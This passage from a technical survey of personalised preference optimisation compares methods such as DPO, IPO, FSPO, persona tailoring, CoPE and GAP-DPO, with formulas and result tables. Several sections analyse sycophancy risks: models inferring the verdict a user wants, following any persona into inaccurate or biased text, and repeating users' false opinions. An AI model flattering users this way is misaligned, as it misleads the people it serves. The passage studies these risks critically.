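The two losses differ most when preferences are consistent. If a share $p$ of the labels favours one response, the DPO loss is smallest at $h=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The average IPO loss is $p(h-T)^2+(1-p)(h+T)^2$, where $T=1/(2\beta)$, which is smallest at $h=(2p-1)T$. The table gives these values in nats for a beta of 0.1.

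| Share of labels favouring the response | Best $h$ under DPO | Best $h$ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced IPO and traced this difference to what each method maximises. Both methods balance a function of the preference probability $q$ against the KL penalty. For DPO the function is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which has no upper limit and so outweighs any penalty when $q$ is close enough to 1. Raising $q$ from 99% to 99.9% increases this function by as much as raising $q$ from 50% to 91%. For IPO the function is $q$ itself, which cannot exceed 1.

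Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suggest why RLHF may suffer less from this problem than DPO. Perfectly consistent labels imply infinite rewards, but RLHF's separate reward model learns only finite ones in practice, which keeps the final model closer to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can reach an IPO loss of zero and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than IPO's finite target. A smaller beta raises the target and makes this less likely, but it also lets the model move further from the reference model. Singh and colleagues settled on a beta of 0.005, which puts the target at 100 nats. For a 250-word response, that is only about 0.3 nats per token, but it multiplies the odds of the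 preferred response over the rejected one by about $10^{43}$. In the family-night example, IPO training would keep pushing $h$ from 30 towards 100, by which point DPO at a beta of 0.1 would have almost stopped increasing it.

So at this setting, IPO allows a very large gap, though not an infinite one. The choice of loss also made little difference to the results. In the largest test, FSPO's win rate against the original Llama was 82.6% with IPO and 81.3% with DPO.

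### How much a few choices can convey

Each choice has two outcomes, so $N$ choices on a fixed set of pairs can form $2^N$ patterns, or 256 for eight choices. Two users who make the same eight choices produce identical prompts, so the model has to treat them alike, however much they differ otherwise. The largest FSPO test had 1,500 simulated users, or about six per pattern on average.

In practice, a model can distinguish even fewer users, because some choices are predictable. If almost everyone prefers the comedy, the journalist's choice reveals little about her. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) therefore use the user's earlier answers to select each new pair, aiming to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. From about ten answers, their method estimates how much weight the user gives to each of several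 learned reward functions. Real users preferred its responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. Singh and colleagues did not select pairs this way. They see the limited information as partly an advantage, because they expect a simple representation of the user to carry over better from simulated users to real ones.

A model trained with FSPO can also write a description of the user from the choices in the prompt, then answer the question using both the choices and the description. To train the first step, Singh and colleagues had the model write descriptions of each simulated user and marked as chosen the one closer in meaning to the user's true description. This requires a true description, which real users generally don't have. *POPI* (2025) avoids this requirement by training the model that writes the descriptions on how well its descriptions help a second model fit the user's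 choices.

This step raised FSPO's win rate in the largest test from 82.6% to 90.3%. The original Llama won 90.9% when its prompt contained the user's true description, and Singh and colleagues conclude that FSPO effectively recovers that description. Their example suggests a looser match. The true user is a 53-year-old travel blogger who is interested in van life, enjoys dark humour and values long-term financial security. The model described a nature lover who cares more about human connection than possessions, and when the user asked about volunteering, it suggested community gardens and wildlife conservation. These suggestions are reasonable, but they would suit many people and don't draw on her travel or writing, so a response can evidently win without a very accurate description of the user.

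A description is shorter than eight pairs of responses, so a developer could store it and drop the pairs from later prompts. However, *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) notes that a user's own history preserves details that a distilled persona discards, such as exactly how generously the user rates.

### A million synthetic choices

Singh and colleagues found no large, high-quality public dataset of real people's everyday preferences, so they generated about 1.4 million examples for training and testing. They borrowed the approach from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many randomised simulations so that the real world will resemble one of them. Each simulated user corresponds to one of those simulations.

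The responses first had to differ enough for users to disagree about them. When Singh and colleagues sampled ten answers to a question from Llama 3.2 3B, the answers had an average similarity score of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. They got more variety by asking for several viewpoints on the question and then for a response from each. For someone who wants to learn to cook, for example, one viewpoint was to watch videos and another was to take a class. This reduced the similarity to 0.78, and using several models reduced it to 0.71.

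The simulated users also had to be consistent. A language model chose between responses based on a description of the user, but a short description leaves many preferences unstated. A user with no stated diet might prefer the vegan cake in one pair and the steakhouse in another. When a description did not settle a pair, Singh and colleagues had the model pick a response at random and add a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice in future. They then relabelled the user's pairs with the fuller description. The journalist's description clearly grew this way, since it covers sustainable practices, Feng Shui and a preference for substance over presentation.

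This reduced the entropy of the labels, a measure of how unpredictable they are, from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly the difference between a labeller who gives the same answer 66% of the time and one who gives it 97% of the time. Singh and colleagues also discarded pairs whose label changed when the two responses swapped places. They regenerated the data if users disagreed too much, because a model can only apply what it learns from one user to another if the two have something in common.

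Real people are probably much less consistent than this, so eight choices from a real person are likely to predict the ninth less reliably.

### Results with simulated users

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on reviews of films, shows and books, on explanations for people with different levels of education, and on general questions. Using each user's description, GPT-4o compared each method's response with that of the original Llama, which had no information about the user. The table gives the win rates. For reviews, the "new combinations" are users whose preferences appeared in training only separately, such as those who want a review that is both short and negative.

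| Method | Reviews, users in training | Reviews, new combinations | Explanations, five levels | Explanations, 550 users | General questions, 1,500 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama with choices in prompt | 69% | 59% | 92% | 81% | 63% |
| SFT with choices in prompt | 66% | 71% | 91% | 83% | 63% |
| FSPO | 80% | 74% | 98% | 92% | 83% |
| FSPO with inferred description | 92% | 85% | not reported | not reported | 90% |

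Singh and colleagues report an average win rate of 87% for FSPO, but not all of this comes from personalisation. On the general questions, a model trained with IPO on pooled pairs and given no information about the user won 72.4% of comparisons against the same opponent. Its gain over an even 50% is about two-thirds of FSPO's.

On the general questions, FSPO also needed more than four choices in the prompt to improve on the pooled model. Its win rate was 65.7% with one choice, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with reward models. When there was little data per user, methods that take information about the user as an input did not beat an ordinary reward model that ignores the user.

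### Users who want a particular verdict

Some of the simulated users in the reviews task want positive reviews and others want negative ones. The model learns from their choices which conclusion to reach, as well as how to express it. When FSPO's model was asked to review *The Dark Knight* for a user who likes short, negative reviews, it called the film fun but forgettable. For a user who likes long, negative reviews, it wrote a furious attack on the sequel instead. GPT-4o was instructed to consider how well each response suited the user, so a review could do well by giving the verdict the user wanted.

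This is harmless if the model is writing a review in the user's own voice, which is how Singh and colleagues describe the task. But it also shows that a model can infer from eight choices which verdict someone wants and give that verdict on something new. A model could use the same ability to infer that a user likes to hear that their business plan is good. Singh and colleagues did not test anything like this.

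In FSPO, unlike in P-DPO, a new user's choices do not train the model, so repeatedly choosing agreement cannot keep pushing the model's probabilities further apart. The choices can only bring out behaviour that the model learned from other users or can generalise from them. If enough users in training preferred agreement, however, a few choices in favour of it might be enough to make the model agree with the new user.

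Singh and colleagues warn that FSPO could reinforce users' biases and create echo chambers. They took no steps to prevent this, but they limited their work to questions, such as where to travel, for which they expected any amplified bias to be benign. They say the problem has not arisen in their model, but they report no measurements of it.

### Results with real people

Fifty people recruited online first chose between responses to a set of questions, then compared FSPO's responses with another model's on 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's responses to the original Llama's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model that had received only SFT on the synthetic data 72.3% of the time. Singh and colleagues combine these results into the 70% they report. They kept the length, formatting and number of viewpoints similar, so the preference for FSPO was not simply due to longer responses.

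The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of about $6\times10^{-9}$ corresponds to roughly 250 comparisons, fewer than the 550 expected if 50 people each answered 11 questions, perhaps because each person's questions were split between the two opponents. The test also treats every answer as independent, although each person gave several. Still, the preference for FSPO is large enough that it is probably real.

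The more serious problem is that neither of the models FSPO was compared with had been trained with IPO on the synthetic pairs, so we cannot tell from the study how much of FSPO's advantage came from information about the user. Pooled training produced most of the gain with simulated users, and in the study of PRISM's returning participants, ordinary DPO did nearly as well as P-DPO. A comparison with a pooled model would have been much more informative.

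Singh and colleagues did make that comparison on the PRISM data, though only for ranking existing responses. FSPO predicted people's held-out choices correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. This is good evidence that a person's earlier choices help predict later ones. But PRISM includes conversations about whether the moon landing was faked and who is right in the war between Israel and Hamas, so FSPO's accuracy could partly come from favouring responses that match the user's views.

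### Inferring who would prefer each response

Persona tailoring starts from pooled preference pairs. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had a large language model infer who would prefer the chosen response, then swapped the labels and had it infer who would prefer the rejected one. Each persona is a sentence that gives a trait of the user and the preference that follows from it. The researchers told the model to use general characteristics and not to copy details from the responses. The results are not per-user pairs, because the personas describe hypothetical people.

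Without the journalist's description, the model might infer from a choice of the comedy in the family-night pair that the user is warm and sociable and prefers stories with humour and heart. From a choice of the documentary, it might infer that the user is curious and prefers entertainment that teaches them something. Both inferences are plausible, but the first is probably wrong about the journalist, because the viewpoint behind the comedy was to avoid mainstream films and her description mentions a taste for variety and innovation. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a single choice has many possible explanations.

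They therefore tested whether a persona would explain the choice, not whether it described the person who made it. GPT-4o read each persona and picked the response it thought such a user would prefer. With personas from the largest Llama 3.1 model, it picked the intended response 91% of the time, and it did only slightly worse with personas for rejected responses than with those for chosen ones. Three PhD students who rated 80 personas found both kinds plausible but thought those for rejected responses would apply to somewhat fewer people.

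Balepur and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B, first with SFT and then with DPO. The prompt contained the question and the persona inferred from the chosen response, and the reference model received the same prompt. In the family-night example, the prompt would contain the question and the sentence about humour and heart, and DPO would raise the probability of the comedy relative to the documentary. With their beta of 0.1, the loss would be 0.049 if $h$ had reached 30 as before. The persona of the curious user would not be used in training.

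As a result, persona tailoring never shows the model one question with two personas that call for different winners, which FSPO can do. The model has to learn what personas mean by comparing examples with different questions. In each example, the persona tends to describe someone who likes the qualities of the winning answer, such as detail or bluntness. This seems to need surprisingly little data. The largest of the three datasets supplied fewer than 1,000 pairs for DPO, compared with hundreds of thousands of examples for FSPO.

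Balepur and colleagues also tried training on the rejected responses together with their personas. With DPO, this usually gave worse results than training without personas. They suggest that a rejected response may suit someone's tastes in one respect and still be poor, and that DPO learned the flaws that led most people to reject it.

### What it does for uncommon preferences

The main test compared persona tailoring with DPO on the same data without personas. At test time, both models had a persona in the prompt. The judge model Prometheus compared their responses for personalisation and quality, and Balepur and colleagues combined the results into a score, where 0 means the models are equal and 100 means persona tailoring won every comparison that was not a tie.

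Persona tailoring scored 13.4 on average with personas inferred from chosen responses and 23.7 with those inferred from rejected responses. These scores mean it won about 57% and 62% of comparisons, excluding ties. The judge was fairly unreliable, agreeing with two of the researchers only 62% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

The "uncommon" preferences are mostly ordinary. In BeaverTails, a set of questions asking for advice and information, the words most typical of the personas for rejected responses were "to-the-point", "directness" and "concise". Those for chosen responses included "meticulous" and "diverse". Most labellers had preferred longer answers, and ordinary DPO learned this so well that it often failed to give short answers to users who wanted them. Li and colleagues simulated much the same conflict with long and short summaries. Here, a sentence describing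 the user in the prompt partly resolves it.

The advantage for common preferences is less certain. In a set of Anthropic dialogues, about a fifth of the responses repeated themselves without ending. The scores for common preferences were slightly positive or about −11, depending on how Balepur and colleagues treated these responses. The scores for uncommon preferences were positive either way.

Personalisation also reduced general quality somewhat. On the Anthropic dialogues, Prometheus rated the response from ordinary DPO, this time with no persona in its prompt, as better 49% of the time, and the tailored response as better 25% of the time. Balepur and colleagues point out that a response written for one person appeals to fewer people, so a judge that is not given the persona may rate it lower.

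In a small test with real users, eight students wrote 144 personas of their own and rated both models' responses. On BeaverTails questions, they found the responses from persona tailoring clearly more personal and no worse at answering the question. On the Anthropic dialogues, the improvement was minor.

### A model that follows every persona

Balepur and colleagues say that their model treats all personas as harmless, and that this leads to sycophancy. Someone could write a persona to get inaccurate or biased text from it. They also warn of confirmation bias, since a user who asks for information that fits their view will get a response that confirms it, even if the view is false. Their evidence is a set of example responses, so it does not show how often this happens.

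The behaviour is unsurprising given the training data. Balepur and colleagues filtered out unsafe responses and inferred each persona from the response it was paired with. In almost every example, the persona was therefore relevant to the question and the chosen response satisfied it, so the model had little opportunity to learn that it should sometimes disregard a persona. They propose adding undesirable personas to the training data to teach the model when to decline, instructing it to ignore harmful requests, and screening personas before the model receives them.

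*DRIFTLENS* (2026) describes preference pairs that train something close to the opposite behaviour. Each pair combines a question with an irrelevant persona. The chosen response is accurate and, where appropriate, points out that the persona is irrelevant, while the rejected response is vague or distracted by the persona. This is promising, but irrelevant personas are the easy case. If someone who believes that vaccines are dangerous asks about vaccinating their child, the belief is relevant, and a good response might adjust its tone and emphasis without changing the facts. Training for that would need pairs in which both responses acknowledge the belief but only the rejected one changes the facts to suit it.

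Few people would ask to be flattered, so a persona that the user writes is unlikely to include that preference. FSPO lacks this safeguard because it could infer the preference from choices that the user made without noticing the pattern. If the model also writes a description of the user, the user or developer can read and correct it. Otherwise, the inference stays hidden in the model's processing of the prompt.

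## Building pairs from a user's writing when nobody has labelled them

P-DPO, FSPO and persona tailoring all learn from choices between two responses, made by a person or by a language model simulating one. Few users make such choices, but many have written a lot of text, such as emails, reviews and reports. Something a user wrote can serve as the chosen response to the prompt it answers. Finding a rejected response is harder, because people rarely keep the versions they would have disliked. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the pair selection problem.

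### Edits

A user who edits a model's draft creates a preference pair, with the edited version as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one. Ganesh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing AI Models Using Low-rank Adaptation and Direct Preference Optimization*, propose training on such edits so that a model learns the user's style without the user having to rate responses. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of extra weights, known as an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* describes a similar system for grading. Teaching assistants see two AI-written comments on a student's answer and can choose one, modify it or write their own. Between assignments, DPO trains the model on these preferences.

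A user may edit a draft to correct a wrong date, soften the tone or remove a sentence that contradicts their views, and DPO trains the model to prefer the edited version in every case. A user may also send a draft unchanged because it was good or because they were in a hurry. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2025) combines three uses of the same edit, treating it as a preference, an example to imitate and a penalty to reduce.

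### The user's text against a generated one

Most of what people have written did not start as a model's draft. For such texts, Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, generate the rejected response. Their method, CoPE, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on other people's texts, so that it learns the task, such as writing headlines.
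2. Train an adapter on the user's own texts with SFT.
3. For each prompt the user has answered, sample three responses from the task-tuned model.
4. Mark the one with the lowest implicit reward as rejected. This is the response whose probability the adapter has raised least or lowered most.
5. Train the adapter with DPO, with the user's own text as the chosen response.

CoPE also uses contrastive decoding when it writes new text. At each token, it compares the user-tuned and task-tuned models and favours tokens that are relatively more likely under the user-tuned model. In one example, the real headline for an article about a series of photographs ended in "(PHOTOS)", and so did CoPE's. The adapter without DPO or contrastive decoding got the subject right but left out the tag, and the task-tuned model wrote about making a photo gallery at home.

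Bu and colleagues measured how closely the output resembled what the user had written using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. CoPE's ROUGE-L was on average 5.7% higher than that of the adapter trained only with SFT. DPO contributed part of this gain. On scientific abstracts, DPO alone raised ROUGE-L from 0.218 to 0.230, contrastive decoding alone raised it to 0.232, and the two together raised it to 0.239. On headlines, DPO raised it only from 0.181 to 0.182.

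The test users were the 100 with the longest histories. They averaged between 261 and 1,297 past texts, depending on the task, which is far more than most people could supply.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes DICE, a method that samples responses from the model and uses the one with the highest implicit reward as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. Jin and colleagues describe CoPE as doing the same, but CoPE's chosen response is always the user's own text. DICE was designed for general alignment and starts from a model already trained with one round of DPO on human choices. It needs a length penalty, because without one the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The implicit reward reflects only what the earlier training taught the model, so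 selecting pairs this way can reinforce that training's mistakes as easily as its successes.

### Other people's text as the rejected response

Other people's writing can serve as the rejected responses, since it can show how the user's writing differs from theirs. But the user may not dislike what other people wrote.

In *P-Check*, Seo and Lee (2026) train a small model to write a checklist for each user and question, with criteria such as stating facts and avoiding subjective advice. A judge then scores responses against the checklist. The criteria come only from pairs that people labelled. A language model also writes responses for three users with very different preferences, but Seo and Lee use these only to weight the criteria. A criterion gets more weight if removing it would bring the other responses' scores closer to the chosen response's score.

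The judge can then label new pairs for DPO. When Seo and Lee trained Llama 3 8B on pairs labelled this way, its score on BESPOKE, a benchmark of personalised answers, rose from 51.6 to 61.2. The best other labelling method reached 56.6. Removing the responses written for other users lowered the judge's accuracy on PRISM choices only slightly, from 65.1% to 63.5%, which is within the margin of error.

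In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present C-BPO, a method that uses individually labelled texts instead of pairs. Each of the user's texts counts as a positive example and each text from a sample of other users counts as a negative example, so the texts need not answer the same prompt. Let $r$ be a text's implicit reward and $\delta$ the midpoint between the average rewards of the two groups. The loss is $-\log\sigma(r-\delta)$ for a positive example and $-\log\sigma(\delta-r)$ for a negative example.

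But other users' texts also contain much that the user would have written, such as the standard phrasing of an abstract. Ma and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance by applying KTO and BCO, two existing methods for learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, to the same data. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
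|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-tuned model, not personalised | 0.357 | 0.289 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.514 |
| SFT on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO, other users' texts as negatives | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO, other users' texts as negatives | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

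KTO and BCO did worse on all five tasks than training with SFT on the user's texts alone. On headlines and titles, they did worse than a model with no personalisation. Both scored even lower when the negatives came from the users whose texts were most like the target user's.

C-BPO corrects for the overlap. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the other users' texts might just as well have been the target user's. The average thumbs-down loss on the other users' texts is then

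$$L_{\mathrm{other}}=\alpha L_{\mathrm{user}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{different}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{user}}$ is the loss the user's own texts would have if they counted as thumbs-down, and $L_{\mathrm{different}}$ is the loss on the texts that really do differ. Rearranging gives $L_{\mathrm{different}}=(L_{\mathrm{other}}-\alpha L_{\mathrm{user}})/(1-\alpha)$. C-BPO uses this in place of $L_{\mathrm{other}}$ and sets it to zero if it would be negative. To estimate $\alpha$, Ma and colleagues train a classifier to tell the user's texts from other people's and see how often it confuses them.

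For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the user's texts all have implicit rewards 0.5 above $\delta$, and the other users' texts all have rewards 0.5 below it. Then $L_{\mathrm{other}}$ is 0.474 and $\alpha L_{\mathrm{user}}$ is 0.487. The corrected loss is therefore zero, and training stops lowering the rewards of the other users' texts, whereas the uncorrected loss would keep lowering them.

In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a group of similar users, personalised it to one of them, and measured the probability it then assigned to the others' texts. BCO reduced these probabilities significantly, while C-BPO largely preserved them. This is good evidence that the harm is real, but it concerns only wording. Ma and colleagues did not test whether the model also loses the true statements and sensible cautions that the users' texts have in common.

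### Choosing pairs by their effect on a score

Likelihood rules such as DICE's do not account for whether the chosen response is better for the user. Jin and colleagues' GAP-DPO starts from a utility score $q(y)$ for how well response $y$ suits the user, then selects the pair whose DPO step should raise the model's average utility most.

Let $f$ be the average utility of the model's responses to one prompt. For each response, let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction in which changing the model's weights raises that response's log-probability fastest. The gradient of $f$ is the average of $q(y)\,g(y)$ over the model's responses. With only two responses to go on, Jin and colleagues estimate it, up to a constant factor, as

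$$\widehat{\nabla f}=q^+g^+ + q^-g^-$$

where the plus sign marks the chosen response and the minus sign the rejected one. One DPO step on this pair moves the weights in the direction

$$d=\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,(g^+-g^-)$$

where $z$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards. For a small step, the change in $f$ is proportional to the inner product of these two vectors:

$$\delta f=\beta(1-\sigma(z))\Big[q^+\|g^+\|^2-q^-\|g^-\|^2-(q^+-q^-)\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\Big]$$

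Computing this for every possible pair would be too expensive, because each gradient has as many entries as the model has trainable weights. Jin and colleagues therefore assume that the gradients of different responses are nearly orthogonal, so $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\approx 0$, and that their squared lengths are both about the same constant, $C$. What remains is

$$\delta f\approx C\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,(q^+-q^-)$$

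At the start of a DPO round, the trained model equals the reference model, so $z$ is 0 and $\delta f\approx\frac{C\beta}{2}(q^+-q^-)$. The best pair is therefore the response with the highest utility against the one with the lowest, which is the utility-gap rule.

Jin and colleagues report no measurements to support either assumption. Two responses to one prompt often share wording, so their gradients may well be correlated. But if the squared lengths are equal and the correlation is $\rho$, the bracket becomes $C(1-\rho)(q^+-q^-)$, which keeps the same sign.

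Unequal gradient lengths are a bigger problem, because a longer response has more tokens contributing to its gradient. Suppose the chosen response has a utility of 0.7 and the rejected one 0.3, but the rejected response's squared gradient length is three times the chosen one's. With orthogonal gradients, the bracket is proportional to $0.7-0.9=-0.2$, so the estimate predicts a loss even though the chosen response's utility is 0.4 higher. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selecting pairs on purpose biases the estimate, and they do not claim that every selected pair will help.

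The following invented example shows how the rules differ. A user has reviewed a kettle, and the model produces four drafts from the same prompt. The log-ratio compares each draft's probability under a user-tuned model with its probability under the base model. Utility measures how closely each draft resembles the user's review.

| Draft | Log-ratio | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 0.40 |
| B | +1 | 0.70 |
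| C | −1 | 0.20 |
| D | −4 | 0.50 |

Selecting by likelihood, as DICE does, pairs A against D. That pair has a utility gap of −0.10, so the DPO step should make the model slightly worse. The utility-gap rule pairs B against C, which has a gap of +0.50.

Jin and colleagues also tried an error-gated rule, which keeps the factor $1-\sigma(z)$ and estimates $z$ from an earlier or auxiliary model. If the log-ratios above supply the estimate and beta is 1, B over C has a margin of 2 and scores $0.50\times\sigma(-2)=0.06$, because the user-tuned model already ranks them correctly. D over C has a smaller gap, 0.30, but the model ranks them in the wrong order by 3 nats, so the pair scores $0.30\times\sigma(3)=0.29$ and wins.

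The approximation gets worse as training moves the model away from the one that produced the candidates. GAP-DPO can therefore generate new candidates and select new pairs after each pass through the data. Jin and colleagues found no clear advantage in doing this in their experiments, so by default they select pairs once.

### How well GAP-DPO worked

The main tests used a shared Llama 2 7B model and 50 users with long histories. The prompt could include the user's most relevant past texts, much as FSPO includes past choices. For each training prompt, the model generated ten candidates, and each candidate's utility was its ROUGE score against the user's actual text. Jin and colleagues used DPO because IPO had done much worse in preliminary tests, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.252 on film and television reviews, compared with 0.355 for DPO. The table gives ROUGE-1 on later texts by the same users.

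| Method | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-tuned model | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| SFT adapter for each user | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.227 | 0.339 |
| DPO, user's text against a random sample | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| CoPE's pairs | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.341 |
| DICE's pairs | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Utility gap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
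| Error-gated utility gap | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

The error-gated rule beat the best baseline by 7% to 17%. Most of the gain came from the utility gap, and the gate made a noticeable difference only on headlines. Ordinary DPO was slightly ahead on book reviews when measured by METEOR, another measure of overlap.

Some of the baselines were weaker than the methods they represent. The version of CoPE tested had no per-user adapters or contrastive decoding, and DICE lacked its length penalty. All the preference methods trained for five epochs, whereas Bu and colleagues had trained DPO for one or two at a tenth of the learning rate. This may explain why CoPE did so badly here. In a second experiment, the SFT adapters scored 0.365 on the book reviews, which would reduce the error-gated rule's lead there to about 6%.

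On three of the four datasets, ordinary DPO did worse than the task-tuned model it started from. This is the most puzzling result, because by the utility-gap rule ordinary DPO should have done best. Its chosen response was the user's own text, which has a perfect ROUGE score, so its utility gaps were almost certainly larger than those between two generated drafts. However, the derivation assumes that both responses come from the model, and a person's text differs from a model's in many ways unrelated to the individual. DPO may have pushed the model away from its normal output without teaching it to write like the user. GPT-5 rated the quality of five sample abstracts from this model between 2 and 4 out of 10. Part of GAP-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO may therefore come from generating both responses. DICE also generates both, so comparing GAP-DPO with it is a fairer test of selecting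 by utility, although DICE's rule doesn't use the user's real text.

Jin and colleagues also tried other users' book reviews as the rejected responses. Ordinary DPO did better with these than with generated responses (0.360 compared with 0.332), but the error-gated rule did slightly worse (0.375 compared with 0.386).

Training a separate adapter for each user made GAP-DPO worse. On abstracts, the error-gated rule scored 0.391 with separate adapters and 0.448 with the shared model. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is because each user has too little data for a reliable signal. The drop also suggests that much of what the shared model learned from the pairs was useful for everyone.

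### What a resemblance score rewards

ROUGE can rise without a model learning anything about the individual. In Bu and colleagues' test on headlines, task training raised ROUGE-1 from 0.119 to 0.200, and what CoPE learned from the user added 0.005. On reviews, task training added almost nothing, while CoPE raised the score from 0.289 to 0.335.

Text can also score highly without being true. A model given little more than a title has to invent the findings in an abstract. For a paper comparing ways to assign orientations to points in an image, the error-gated model wrote an abstract that included better detection on a dataset the real abstract does not mention. GPT-5 gave this abstract 7 out of 10 for agreement with the real one and 8 for quality.

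Training a model to write like the user makes sense for a ghostwriter, but how people write is weak evidence of what they want to read. Someone who writes furious reviews may still want a calm answer to a medical question. If a developer trained a general assistant on pairs like these, the chosen responses would contain the user's opinions, including false ones, and DPO would make the model more likely to state them. None of these experiments measured this effect. In Bu and colleagues' review task, the prompt already contained the user's star rating and summary, so the model did not have to work out which verdict the user wanted.

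A resemblance score also rewards a model for repeating the user's past writing. If a user has changed their mind or their style, the old texts still count as chosen. If they accept drafts in the old style, those drafts may become training data for the next round. Jin and colleagues warn that personalisation could create echo chambers and reduce exposure to other viewpoints, but they did not measure either effect. Their test texts were later than their training texts, so a model stuck in an outdated style would have scored somewhat lower, but nobody checked whether users' writing became narrower over time.

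The derivation works with any fixed score, so a developer could use one that also penalises false claims. Suppose draft B, the closest to the user's kettle review, repeats a false claim and loses 0.40 for it. Its utility drops to 0.30, and the utility-gap rule would choose D over C instead.

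## Eight personalisation methods compared: accuracy, minority users and lost safety

The papers on P-DPO, FSPO and GAP-DPO each used different data and different baselines, so their results don't show which method is best. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on the same three datasets. The researchers, from Cambridge and the AI company Cohere, also tested whether fitting a model to individuals makes it less safe or worse at reasoning.

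They trained reward models, not DPO policies, on per-user pairs. Some of their results should carry over to DPO, because it fits its implicit reward with the same Bradley–Terry loss. If a reward model can't learn a user's preferences from a set of pairs, DPO will probably struggle with the same pairs. But a reward model's accuracy is a much weaker guide to what a trained model will write. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports that accuracy is a very poor way to choose personalised reward models for guiding generation. P-DPO also ranked pairs accurately for the workers who liked short summaries, but it generated empty summaries for them.

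### How much users disagree

Dong and colleagues call a pair controversial if any user's choice differs from the others', and highly controversial if at least 30% of users depart from the majority. They count someone as a minority user if that person's choices match the majority vote on fewer than half of the pairs.

| Dataset | Users | Samples | Controversial | Highly controversial | Majority vote matches user |
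|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 53,000 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 179,000 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 333,000 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The datasets have different numbers of users, so these percentages aren't quite comparable. A pair counts as highly controversial with two dissenters in P-SOUPS or TL;DR, but with three in PersonalLLM. Much of the disagreement in PersonalLLM comes from one user, who agrees with the majority vote only 33% of the time.

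Consistency within a user means making the same choice when shown the same pair again. The simulated users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are perfectly consistent by construction. The consistency of the real workers in TL;DR is unknown, but Dong and colleagues think that people rarely exceed 0.9. This figure is only a rough guide because it is based on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable a survey is, not the share of answers that people repeat.

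One measure of the room for personalisation is the gap between a pooled reward model's accuracy and the users' consistency. The pooled model is right 49% of the time on P-SOUPS, which leaves 51 points, and 64% of the time on TL;DR, which leaves up to 26 points, the same as for PersonalLLM. On TL;DR, however, a perfect pooled model, which would always predict the majority vote, would match each worker 81% to 87% of the time, so personalisation could add only 3 to 9 points. Most of the 26-point gap exists because the pooled model judges summaries poorly.

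### Users made from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and eight responses to each from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They simulated users with ten existing reward models. User $i$ gives a response the score

$$R_i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{ib}\,\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

where the weights $w_{ib}$ are random. If nearly all the weight falls on one reward model, the user behaves like that model. If the weights are nearly even, all users want much the same thing.

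Zollo and colleagues' users had more varied preferences than users simulated by giving a reward model written descriptions of people. The most popular response won a majority of the votes on about 90% of prompts with the description-based users, compared with about half with Zollo and colleagues' users.

Each of the eight users in Dong and colleagues' experiment is a single reward model. The minority user is therefore a reward model that scores responses differently from the other seven, not a person with unusual values. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users accurately represent human behaviour.

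### Which methods learned the preferences

The table gives the share of held-out pairs that each method ranked correctly with the most training data. All the trained methods used Llama 2 7B.

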